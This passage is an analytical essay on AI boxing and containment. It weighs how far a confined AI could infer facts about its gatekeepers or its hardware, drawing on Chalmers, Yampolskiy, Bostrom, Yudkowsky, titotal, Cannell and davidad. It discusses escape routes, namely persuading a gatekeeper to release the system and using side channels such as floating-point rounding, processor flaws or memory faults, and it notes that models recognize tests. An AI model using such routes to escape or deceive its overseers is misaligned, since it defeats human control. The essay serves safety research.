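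Chalmers's advice contains a related tension. A footnote lists seven maxims, including giving AI systems human-friendly values and minimizing input, but a system that values human survival must have some idea of what humans are. Makers who keep it ignorant of people also can't observe how it treats them. Where possible, Chalmers would first choose AI based on human beings, such as a computer emulation of a brain, which would know from its own experience how people think. He proposes the protective measures mainly for AI that isn't based on humans, and hopes that emulations would be less dangerous because they would share our basic values.

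The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that we are probably simulated, and that our creators are likely to destroy us before we can threaten them. In his reply, Chalmers said that most simulations would probably go unobserved. Superintelligent beings might run millions at once, leave them overnight and collect statistics at the end. He thought the greatest danger of leakage came from simulations that somebody observes. By his own earlier argument, the statistics would leak something too. But if the beings looked only at an average over a million worlds, one world could shift it by no more than a millionth of the possible range, so an inhabitant would have very little influence over whoever reads it.

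### An initial period of safety

Chalmers still recommends simulated worlds. He writes that confining an AI++ may be hopeless, but that the prospects are better for AI and the early stages of AI+. If makers avoid red pills and communication, they can reasonably expect at least an initial period to observe these systems without giving them control over our world. They could leave systems with undesirable properties in isolation and gradually remove the barriers for better ones, beginning with limited communication and only later connecting them to machinery and giving them access to their own code.

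The concession depends on the makers not talking to the system. Chalmers thought that even an AI+, if it could talk to people, would presumably find many things to say that would convince them to let it out. AI+ also ranges from slightly above the cleverest person to just below AI++, and makers would need to know when the initial period was ending. Chalmers tentatively suggested that the time to decide might come when the systems begin designing systems as intelligent as themselves.

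*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) lists confinement among the most promising proposals for the medium term but not among those for the long term. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy considers secure long-term confinement unlikely.

### Yampolskiy's definition

In his paper on leakproofing, Yampolskiy replaced Chalmers's image of a leak with a definition. He defined the confinement problem as restricting an AI to an environment from which it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the confinement authority has authorized the exchange. An AI that breaks this restriction has escaped. Legitimate channels are those the designers intended to carry information, such as the text link to the gatekeeper, and covert channels are those they didn't.

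The definition covers information leaking in as well as out, because "exchange" includes both directions. But it separates authorized exchanges from unauthorized ones without considering how much the system learns from the authorized ones. A gatekeeper's questions may all be authorized, and the system may learn a great deal about the gatekeeper from them. If the gatekeeper is also the confinement authority and decides to open the box, everything that follows is authorized, so the system hasn't technically escaped. The definition therefore suits technical breaches much better than release by a gatekeeper.

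Yampolskiy's analysis links AI boxing to computer security, where Butler Lampson described a confinement problem in 1973. Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and doesn't want it to pass the data to the program's owner. The program can do this without understanding people, because its owner is outside and willing to receive the data. A boxed AI has no such partner and must persuade someone who intends to keep it contained, so knowledge of people matters much more in the boxing argument.

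Yampolskiy thought people should never release a system, even if it seemed benign. Chalmers wasn't sure, because somebody would probably produce an unconfined AI+ eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, summarizes Chalmers as saying that confinement is impossible because any useful information people extract from the AI will affect them, "defeating the purpose of confinement." This goes further than Chalmers, who argued that observers can't avoid being affected. They can be affected without releasing the system, just as a weather forecast can lead someone to take an umbrella without giving the forecaster control over them. Yampolskiy's summary also doesn't mention information leaking into the system, although for Chalmers the danger grows with what the system knows about its observers.

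### Restricting what a system is told

A system that answers questions must receive input, since every question is input. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied such systems in *Thinking inside the box* and called them Oracle AIs, which act in the world only by answering questions. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong considers limiting what an oracle can learn or express as well as confining it physically.

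He puts more trust in limiting the output. An oracle that could answer only "yes," "no" or "undetermined" would take considerably longer to manipulate anyone. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so conveying a 1,000-bit message would take at least 631 answers. He ranks limiting the input last among the other measures, below resetting the oracle after each run and surrounding it with layers of simulated reality.

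Armstrong's reason is that an oracle could deduce a great deal from any question, and the people asking wouldn't know how much they had revealed. He explains this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. No general procedure can calculate it, but Armstrong expects a superintelligence to approximate it better than people can. It could therefore find patterns in wording that seemed arbitrary to the people who wrote it. This is a good reason not to assume a question is harmless because it looks that way, but it doesn't follow that the question contains what the oracle would need to persuade the person who typed it.

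To argue that persuasion is dangerous, Armstrong also asks readers to imagine being the oracle. He says most people can think of three or four plausible ways out. But they can do so partly because they already know what people are like. Vinge's readers supplied his prisoner with the same knowledge.

Armstrong describes one way an AI's ignorance could help its questioners. People could put the same question to several quite different oracles that can't communicate and don't know one another's motivations. To deceive the questioners, the oracles would all have to arrive independently at the same lie. The test relies on the oracles' ignorance of one another, so it could still work if they knew a great deal about people.

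Bostrom returned to the problem in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he calls limiting a system's mental faculties or its access to information "stunting." He argues that too little stunting leaves the system dangerous, while too much makes it just another piece of ordinary software. *From: Superintelligence*, a set of reader's notes on the book, records that such limits might make a superintelligence "quite useless."

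Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence without sensors whose builders load its memory only with facts about a narrow technical subject, such as peptide chemistry. He denies that this would guarantee safety, because the facts are also evidence about the people who collected them. What the database included and left out might let the system infer the state of human science, the instruments chemists used, and perhaps something about the minds and societies behind the research. Even without a database, it might learn from its own code and circuits.

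Some of these inferences are much harder than others. A table of measurements is fairly direct evidence of the instrument's precision, but much less direct evidence of whether the gatekeeper now on duty would break a promise. Bostrom's point that withholding data doesn't guarantee safety requires only that such inferences be possible, but the boxing argument requires the system to actually infer from the peptide data how to persuade the gatekeeper.

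## Could it work out what it was not told?

Bostrom's example of a peptide database shows that technical facts can be evidence about the people who collected them, but it does not show how much a very capable reasoner could infer from so little data. Yudkowsky had already given a bold answer in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story in which humanity is the intelligence in the box.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night, stars across the galaxy start to brighten or dim, roughly one every second, timed for observers on Earth. People read the changes as binary digits. The flickering stops after about a month and a half and 4,194,304 digits. The digits form a grid, and more grids arrive at ten-year intervals. Researchers conclude that each grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional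 space, and they work out the physics that moves the objects. The fourth grid adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. By then they have received about 21 million bits, or 2.6 megabytes, about the size of one phone photo.

Thousands of years later, the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach humanity to say "rock." People infer that the creatures aren't very bright and that our universe is probably a simulation on one of their computers. Eventually people persuade the creatures to give them internet access and escape.

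Yudkowsky argues that people, even Einstein, use only a tiny fraction of the evidence in what they see, so a much better reasoner could manage with much less. Outside the story, he gives the example of a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam. He writes that by the third frame it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration," and that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

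### What the people in the story start with

Yudkowsky's reasoners know mathematics, physics and cryptography before the first digit arrives from the flickering stars. Of their advantages, this knowledge is the easiest to assume a boxed AI would share, at least for mathematics, which it could develop by thinking alone.

The people also have an enormous amount of time. The escape takes three days for the creatures and half a billion years for the people, so the people live about 60 billion times faster than the creatures. Vinge's prisoner thought only a million times faster than the masters. A boxed AI would have as much computing time as its builders paid for.

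The repeated frames let people test their theories. Brilliant students who have never studied the message look at the first 32 rows of a grid and try to predict the other 224. Correct predictions are some evidence for a theory, because nobody could have adjusted it to fit rows they hadn't seen. A system that receives one short question has little data to set aside for such a test.

Finally, the creatures want people to understand them. They teach the people a language and then explain how to signal back. The people begin guessing at the creatures' psychology long before this, but they get the internet connection only after about thirty of the creatures' minutes in contact with them, or about 3.5 million years for the people. So even in Yudkowsky's story, the people don't escape using the pictures alone. The pictures are enough for them to work out the physics, but they also use conversation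 to learn how to persuade their keepers.

### How much a bit can tell

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limits what anyone can learn. He notes, for example, that a single bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

Suppose that each of a system's hypotheses definitely predicts whether the next bit will be 1 or 0, and that the hypotheses predicting 1 have a total probability of *p*. If the bit is 1, it eliminates the other hypotheses, which have a probability of 1 − *p*. If it is 0, it eliminates *p*. The expected loss is therefore

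*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than ½ and reaches ½ only when *p* = ½. A surprising bit can do much better. If *p* is 1%, a 1 eliminates 99% of the probability, but the system should expect to see a 1 only once in a hundred times, and the average loss is just under 2%.

Yudkowsky also notes that a bit carries no information about something if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds the reasoner considers possible. Information theorists measure this connection with mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which is the average number of bits by which learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. It is zero when *X* and *Y* are independent. For example, the results of a million fair coin tosses are a million bits of data but reveal nothing about who tossed the coin.

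A further limit concerns thinking itself. Let *X* be a fact about the gatekeeper, *Y* everything the system has to go on, and *Z* whatever it concludes from *Y*. Since *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, the three form a chain, and a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

if *X* → *Y* → *Z*, then *I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

No amount of processing can add information about a fact beyond what the data already contains, and this limit applies even to a superintelligence.

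Intelligence still matters under the theorem, because people often fail to extract information they already have. Most readers learn nothing about the subject of a letter written in a simple cipher, but a good codebreaker can recover every word. Greater intelligence can bring *Z* closer to containing everything that *Y* contains about *X*. Whether a boxed system could understand its gatekeeper therefore depends on what its data contain about the gatekeeper, as well as on how clever it is.

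### Thirty-three bits

Singling out one person among about eight billion takes 33 yes-or-no answers if each answer halves the remaining candidates, since log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 32.9. Each answer is one bit, and 33 bits is about four characters of ordinary computer text. By this calculation, Marta, the guard who asked about the plots of old novels, would seem to identify herself in her first line.

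But only bits that are correlated with Marta's identity count. If she types in a number from a laboratory instrument, most of the digits say something about the sample and nothing about her. Weakly correlated bits count for little. Suppose that each bit gives the right answer to some question about her 60% of the time, with independent errors. It then carries at most

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.029 bits

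about who she is, and the system would need more than 1,100 of them.

The calculation also assumes that the system has a list of people to choose from. Without one, it might conclude that the person typing is fluent, impatient and fond of Dickens, but it couldn't identify them by name. A name would be of little use unless the system had other information about that person. Even if it knew exactly who Marta was, it might still not know what would make her open the box.

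### The ideal reasoner

These limits apply to a reasoner that already has a list of hypotheses and a starting probability for each. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to supply both. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then discards every program whose output conflicts with the data so far and predicts the next digit by a weighted vote of the rest.

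The total weight behind a string of data *x* is

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

To predict the next digit, the reasoner compares *M*(*x*0) with *M*(*x*1). Suppose the data are 01010101. A program that prints "01" forever fits them, and so does one that prints those eight digits and then only ones. The second program needs extra instructions, so it has less weight, and the reasoner expects the next digit to be 0.

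No machine can carry this out exactly. To find all the programs that fit the data, it would have to run them, and some run forever without printing another digit. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general procedure can identify all such programs in advance. A machine can keep finding programs that fit and raising its estimate of *M*(*x*), but it can't in general calculate how close the estimate is to the true value.

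Cruder versions are possible but take a lot of computation. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs exactly 100 bits long (about a dozen characters of text). A computer that tested a billion billion programs per second would take around 40,000 years to try them all. A superintelligence would presumably search much more cleverly, as human scientists do, but then its results would depend on how good its shortcuts were.

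Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction only to show how much a reasoner could in principle learn from its data, and he argues persuasively that this limit is far above anything people achieve. He would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to it. That leaves a wide range in which a real system might fall. Even the ideal reasoner can't learn about something that has no correlation with its data.

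### The falling apple

The webcam example is useful because anyone can check the numbers. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes the acceleration predicted by Newton's theory by a fraction of about

*GM*/(*Rc*²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. That is a little under one part in a billion. Over a fall of one meter, it amounts to 0.7 nanometers. If a webcam covers that meter with 1,000 rows of pixels, each row covers a millimeter, and the correction is less than a millionth of a pixel.

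Averaging over more frames reduces the error only slowly. If each frame gave the apple's position to within a tenth of a pixel, with purely random errors, about 20 billion frames would be needed to shrink the error in the average to the size of the correction. At 30 frames per second, that is more than twenty years of continuous footage of falling apples.

Even with perfect measurements, a reasoner that learns the strength of gravity only by watching apples fall couldn't tell a relativistic correction of this kind from a very slightly stronger pull. To tell them apart, it would need an effect that changes during the fall, such as one that depends on the apple's speed, and after one meter those effects are around two parts in 10¹⁶.

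A computational physicist who writes as titotal gives the fullest criticism of the example in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). On titotal's reading, Yudkowsky claims that three frames would make Newton's theory highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of some grass would make general relativity fairly probable.

titotal concedes that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the system might work out that it was looking at a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could suggest that the object was accelerating. But the returns diminish quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a steady fall contains almost nothing that the first twenty didn't.

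The frames also contain no trace of apples attracting each other. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a meter apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In otherwise empty space, it would move each apple about a nanometer in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the movement is roughly ten times smaller, apparently because of an error in converting the force to an acceleration, but the conclusion is the same.) titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger than the attraction between the apples.

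A webcam would therefore show two apples falling side by side with no visible attraction between them. To explain this with Newton's law, the system would have to suppose that an unseen object, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, was pulling on both. It could more easily suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment that shut out the wind to detect the attraction between objects in a laboratory. titotal concludes that a reasoner, however intelligent it is, needs observations suited to the question and often experiments.

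titotal's own pictures of an apple and some grass turn out to be computer graphics, and the software that made them contained neither theory of gravity. A superintelligence that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world it was looking at.

### Proposing and confirming

Several readers replied that titotal was attacking a stronger claim than Yudkowsky had made. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. One reader argued that a mind familiar with curved geometry might find Einstein's theory about as simple as Newton's, and that people prefer Newton's partly because of how they learn physics. The same reader declined to defend the claim about three frames. titotal answered that general relativity looks simple only to someone who already knows the physics that Einstein knew, such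 as electromagnetism.

Other readers pointed to shadows and colored fringes in the picture as evidence about light, which might lead to relativity by another route. titotal objected that an ordinary camera records only three broad color totals at each point, too few to reconstruct a spectrum. Another reply was that somebody must have made the picture and shown it to the system, which is evidence about the makers. Chalmers made a similar point about the design of a simulated world.

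A more technical reply supports the opposite conclusion. A program that reproduces the video has to describe the apple, the planet and the camera as well as the law of gravity, and those descriptions may be much longer than the law. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner might then prefer stranger laws if they made the camera easier to describe.

Much of this disagreement disappears once proposing a hypothesis is separated from confirming it. Let *N* be Newton's theory, *E* Einstein's and *D* the video. Bayes' theorem gives

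*P*(*E* | *D*) / *P*(*N* | *D*) = [*P*(*E*) / *P*(*N*)] × [*P*(*D* | *E*) / *P*(*D* | *N*)].

Both theories predict the same video as far as a webcam can register, so the last factor is almost exactly 1. The video therefore leaves the odds between them almost unchanged, and titotal is right that the frames couldn't confirm general relativity. Yudkowsky may well be right that a superintelligence would think of the theory, but if so, it would be because of its mathematics and its starting probabilities.

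A boxed system that can generate enough hypotheses might have an accurate description of its gatekeeper among them, along with descriptions of billions of people who don't exist. It can't act on the accurate description until something in its data distinguishes it from the others.

### Facts left out of training

Experiments show that language models, which learn from large collections of text, can sometimes work out a fact that nobody told them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained existing models further on material that implied a fact without stating it. For example, the material might give the distances from an unnamed city to Madrid, Berlin and Rome. No single sentence identifies the city, but a reader with a map could identify it by combining the distances.

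Across five kinds of task, the models could state the hidden information and use it to answer new kinds of questions without writing out any reasoning first. In some cases they succeeded after training on the examples but failed when shown the same examples in a prompt. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the finding. It reports that models can use facts stated earlier in their training to make sense of examples of behavior they see later. It also cites a 2025 result by Betley and colleagues, who found that models can describe, without being told, the behavior they are being trained to display.

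So deleting every sentence that states a fact may not keep the fact from a model, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on data filtering. But the models pieced together the hidden facts from what was scattered through the material, using a great deal of background knowledge, rather than creating new information.

A theoretical paper seems at first to point the other way. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) sets a limit on how often a model can be expected to produce true statements that its training data don't contain. If *f*(*s*) is the probability that the model produces the unseen statement *s*, the total probability it can be expected to place on unseen truths is

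Σ *f*(*s*) × *P*(*s* is true | training data) ≤ the largest *P*(*s* is true | training data).

The step is sound because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. The paper then assumes that truths are rare among possible statements and that the data don't make any unseen statement stand out as likely. These assumptions lower the limit to roughly *e*^(−*m*), where *m* measures how rare truths are. If *m* were 10, the limit would be about 1 in 22,000. The low limit applies to facts about which the data contain few clues, but in the experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, the training data made certain unstated facts stand out.

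Models can also appear to infer something they are actually remembering. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether, and two were invented. The model was right 87% of the time with the names left in but 48% of the time with the names replaced, about the 50% expected from guessing.

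The model still got relativity right every time without the names, because it could recognize the equation. This is a small test of a fairly small model, and stronger models might do better, but it shows how easily a tester could mistake stored knowledge for deduction. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, had a similar problem with agents that were supposed to discover the rules of a simulated world by experiment. When earlier logs were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of experimenting.

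### Models that know only the past

Researchers can withhold everything after a certain date by training a model only on older texts, then ask it about what came later. Telling a present-day model to pretend not to know about later events doesn't reliably remove that knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested training a model on everything up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general test of this kind.

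Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, one of the largest such models, on English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they report how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. The measured surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise for several models around their own cutoff dates.

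talkie had also read nothing about digital computers, so the researchers showed it a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved a few. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model received a program that encoded a message by shifting letters along the alphabet, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That is a real inference about an unfamiliar subject, but a short one, and it started from examples that people had chosen to help.

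Attempts to get models trained on old text to make later discoveries have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a *Nature* feature, describes a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of the elevator thought experiment that helped Einstein toward general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. More often it imitated the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

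Even the near misses need checking, because later information gets into these models. The larger talkie model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. According to a model card for Hla's project, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, one version of the base model includes some data from after 1900. Such leaks make a model look better at inference than it is, so they can't explain the failures.

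The models' small size might explain these failures. Hla's model has 3.29 billion parameters and talkie has 13 billion. Much of talkie's training text also came from poor scans. We can infer very little about a superintelligence from what such models can't do. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that the obstacle is more fundamental. He thinks a language model could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of proposing the assumptions themselves, because Einstein had too little data to find them by generalizing.

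Zahavy's history partly supports Yudkowsky. Einstein developed a great deal of theory from very few new observations, although he started with Newton's physics, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and centuries of astronomy. The word "structurally" looks too strong. Zhang reports that in May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

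Mullainathan and his colleagues got a less encouraging result in physics. They gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned a different wrong law for each system, even though the data contained the right one many times over. The information limits cap what a reasoner can work out, but a real system may fall far short of them.

### From physics to people

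To get released, a boxed system would need to understand people more than physics, but physics is easier to infer from indirect evidence. The same short physical laws hold everywhere, so almost any observation gives some evidence about them. Human psychology depends on many accidents in the evolution of one species and the history of its cultures. A system could know every law of physics and still not know whether the creatures outside its box laid eggs, let alone whether they felt guilty about breaking promises.

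It could guess a little, for instance that creatures who build computers together have some way of cooperating. But many different psychologies would fit that guess, as they would for Chalmers's system with its unknown designers. One of titotal's readers compared this to astronomy. Astronomers can work out what a distant star is made of from its light, but nobody can work out the artistic tastes of aliens who might live near it. titotal added that even astronomers rely on physics first established by experiments on Earth.

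Once the system has a large library of human writing, it no longer needs to deduce fear, flattery, loyalty and regret from chemistry, because the library describes them directly. Levine and colleagues found that talkie did worse on questions of knowledge than a model of the same design trained on the modern web, and that leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. But the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. A box that keeps out today's news may therefore keep out very little about how people think and speak.

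The model talkie predicted events after 1930 less well than earlier ones, which suggests that learning from human writing doesn't make a system good at predicting particular events. But informed people in 1930 also failed to foresee much of what followed, and many of them could still persuade other people.

Learning about a particular gatekeeper usually takes contact with that person or records of what they have said and done. Conversation can carry a lot of information. English holds very roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-word reply might contain around a thousand bits, some of which will reflect the writer's mood, education and opinions. The system can also choose what to ask next, so in titotal's terms it can now run experiments, which the superintelligence watching the apple could not do. A gatekeeper who answers freely gives the system the kind of evidence that the people in Yudkowsky's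 story used, while one who sends only tables of measurements gives it very little.

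## Can a capable system be kept ignorant?

If a boxed system has to know about people before it can talk its way out, its builders could try to keep it from learning about them. A forum comment, *What other methods are there that would in principle allow iteration?*, replaces the question of how to stop the AI from escaping with "How do we prevent information from entering a box?"

Chalmers advised makers to tell a system as little as possible, and Bostrom warned that a system given too little information might be useless. Other writers are more optimistic about how much builders could withhold, and have suggested ways to do it.

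### Raising systems in simulated worlds

In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), Jacob Cannell proposed raising a community of AIs in a virtual universe where they would think they were human. They wouldn't try to leave because they wouldn't believe there was anywhere else to go. The operators could pause the world, rewind it and listen to an inhabitant's inner monologue, but they would stay out of sight. Cannell noted that the safest inhabitants would be atheists, who would reasonably but wrongly believe that their world had no creator.

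He also considered a world with a god who works miracles, issues decrees and promises heaven or hell. Such a god could keep the inhabitants at their work and away from dangerous truths. But unlike the inhabitants of the atheist world, they would know that somebody powerful is watching, and they could plead with that watcher.

Cannell wanted the inhabitants to do useful research, including on faster computers, but inhabitants who understood computers well might guess that they were living in one. He suggested falsifying their scientific record so that brains looked more powerful than they are and computers less powerful, which would make AI seem far off. Too much falsification would spoil the research, so he proposed separate worlds, with poor computers in those where the inhabitants study brains and implausibly powerful brains in those where they study computers.

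One early reader expected the AI to persuade its creators to release it anyway. Cannell called this "an unreasonable leap of faith" if the AI doesn't believe it has creators. That is a good answer to deliberate persuasion but doesn't cover creators who act unprompted. Another reader pointed out that Cannell was proposing to put a whole civilization in a jar for economic gain, and Cannell admitted that he hadn't considered the moral implications. An operator who had considered those implications, and who listened to the inhabitants' thoughts every working day, might want to free them without hearing any argument for it.

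Another objection was that a simulated world would contain evidence of its makers. To look undesigned, the world would have to develop from a simple beginning to a civilization, which would take far too much computing. If the makers took shortcuts, the inhabitants could notice them. Cannell replied that the makers could start the simulation only a few generations back, and that inhabitants whose senses had developed inside it would take its quirks for granted. The objector was confident of not living in a simulation written by anyone less intelligent, but then limited this claim to makers with limited computing power. The objection still stands because any real laboratory has limited computing power.

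However, such traces reveal much more about how somebody built the world than about who did it. Cannell's extreme case was an ideal reasoner whose entire experience was the game Pac-Man. The game's rules explain everything it sees, and he argued that it could never learn enough to get out. It might still suspect a designer, because a maze with four colored ghosts seems unlikely to occur naturally. But it could not work out that the designer was a young man in Japan, or how he might respond to a request for help.

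### Testing designs among wizards

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell proposes using simulated worlds for a different purpose, to test whether a design for AI agents produces individuals who are both capable and altruistic. He calls such a world a simbox, and expects the early ones to be historical or fantasy settings with little technology, because a technologically complex world is harder to keep consistent.

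The testers also want to know whether a design can invent things, so Cannell replaces technology with magic. A good magic system is a hard intellectual puzzle that inhabitants have practical reasons to solve, and it can include counterparts to nuclear weapons or nanotechnology. He now rules out the god with heaven and hell. An inhabitant who helps a neighbor out of fear of damnation gives the testers little evidence of what it would do without that threat.

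Cannell argues that this needn't add much training. If a project needs 20 training runs to find a good design, it can do all 20 in simboxes and then train the chosen design once more with knowledge of the real world, which adds 5% to the number of runs. Critics answer that present models are easy to train because people have already written their training data, while a fantasy world would have to produce its own. Cannell replies that his agents would learn by living in the world, as game-playing AIs do, and that studios already build rich worlds for games. His estimate may be reasonable for agents of that kind, but it doesn't apply to models that learn mainly by reading. He agrees that a system trained on the internet could be very hard to contain, and regards this as a reason to test designs in simboxes first.

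The last run is the plan's weak point as a form of containment. A design that has behaved well among wizards now learns about computers, laboratories and people, and critics worry that it could then turn out to be dangerous. Keeping the system ignorant protects the testers during testing, but the useful system at the end has the knowledge that was withheld.

Some critics also doubt that a very capable system would mistake a test for reality. The real world is large enough to contain an explanation of where the system and its operators came from, whereas a small artificial world is full of things without a history, such as signs in a language that nobody there developed. The more capable the system, the more of these oddities its makers would have to explain away. The critics aim this argument mainly at plans to keep an AI unsure whether its training has ended. The question hasn't occurred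 to Cannell's inhabitants, who have no concept of computation, but if one of them did think of it, they could find the same kinds of oddities.

Recent language models often recognize when someone is testing them. Their training data includes text about AI and how people test it, which a simbox would leave out.

### A world with different builders

A fantasy world still comes from human imaginations. In *Side-channels: input versus output*, the AI safety researcher known as davidad sets a much stricter condition on a system's training inputs. They should be just as likely in a universe where the builders were octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds and where atoms followed Niels Bohr's early model, with electrons circling on fixed orbits.

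The reason is the same one that kept the webcam's data from distinguishing Newton's theory from Einstein's. If the data are equally likely whether humans or octopuses built the system, training does not change its odds between the two. If the same is true for every kind of builder the system can imagine, the data contain no information about the builders for it to extract, however intelligent it is. This is much stronger protection than hoping the system will miss a clue.

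davidad's best example is self-play in Go, the board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. A program that learns by self-play gets the rules and then plays against itself, so every game it studies comes from its own moves. A program that learned from records of human matches would fail the condition, because those records show which mistakes people make and when they resign.

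Even the rules of Go aren't perfectly neutral, because people chose the 19-by-19 board. If other builders would have been equally likely to choose any of 16 sizes, knowing the size provides 4 bits of information. But the system could learn about its builders from those bits only if it had some idea which sorts of builders prefer which boards.

davidad's other example is a simulator of Newtonian physics filled with randomly shaped objects. A system trained on it could help with some engineering, and he accepts that it would carry more risk than the Go player. Almost everything else that people use to train AI fails the condition. Photographs, prices and measurements of real chemicals all depend on the world they come from, and so does every sentence of English.

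The condition therefore also rules out the conversation in the thought experiment. If a gatekeeper types a question in English to a system trained only on Go, the system cannot understand it. If the gatekeeper first teaches it a language, as the creatures in Yudkowsky's story taught humanity, the lessons violate the condition because no octopus would have sent them.

### The claim of zero leakage

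davidad's second condition concerns side channels, the unintended paths by which information enters or leaves a computation. Security specialists commonly advise that some side channels are inevitable. davidad agrees about information leaking out, because a running computer gives off sound and magnetic fields that someone with good instruments can measure. He thinks that builders can prevent it from leaking in.

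A system inside a computation has only its inputs and the steps of the calculation to learn from. A correct calculation gives the same result on every machine, so nobody can tell from the answer 56 whether a laptop or an abacus multiplied 7 by 8. davidad would run the system in a sandbox, a restricted software environment, with no clock, no network and no randomness, on error-correcting memory. The most the system could then learn about its surroundings, beyond what its inputs imply, is that whoever runs it has at least a certain amount of computing power, and davidad isn't confident that the system could establish even that.

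*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022) concludes that with both carefully chosen data and a good enough sandbox, side channels have "0 probability" of giving the system any more information. This is correct, and almost true by definition, for a mathematical function. In practice, the claim depends on whether a real machine can behave like one.

A system could use simple arithmetic to learn about the computer it runs on. A computer stores most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. In the most common format, which has about 16 significant digits, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10¹⁶ from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. One of davidad's readers pointed out that a system could use such differences to infer how its computer divides a long sum among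 several processors. Making the computer deterministic, so that it gives exactly the same result every time, doesn't by itself prevent this.

davidad answered that binary numbers and rounding are natural choices that many kinds of builders would make, and that engineers can filter out the more peculiar features of human computers. The reader thought that each small design decision would still give away a few bits. That seems right, and it means the total isn't zero. But those bits are about the computer, so they might matter for a technical breach and would be of very little help in persuading a gatekeeper.

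Hardware errors are another possible source of information, since a cosmic ray can flip a digit in memory. davidad cites a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. He estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. Even at the worst rate, that gives

20 × 3,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.06

expected faults, or about one fault in every 17 such training runs. A run on 100,000 processors for 100 days would take 240 million device-hours and might have up to five. The 2022 post adds that a random flip is useless to the system anyway. This is a sound argument for truly random errors, which have no correlation with anything the system might want to know.

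Some faults aren't random, however. Processors have design flaws, and their errors can depend on heat or the timing of other operations. A reader worried that a system might find such a flaw and use it as a crude clock, which would reopen many of the side channels the sandbox had closed. davidad replied that blockchain programs must already give identical results on many different computers so that the network can agree on them. He admitted that full determinism is unusual and that no ordinary sandbox provides it. Determinism is even harder to achieve in AI training, where thousands of processors work at once and don't always finish in the same order. Even so, he said he would "bet the farm" that a careful laboratory could stop a task-specific AI from learning any virology through side channels.

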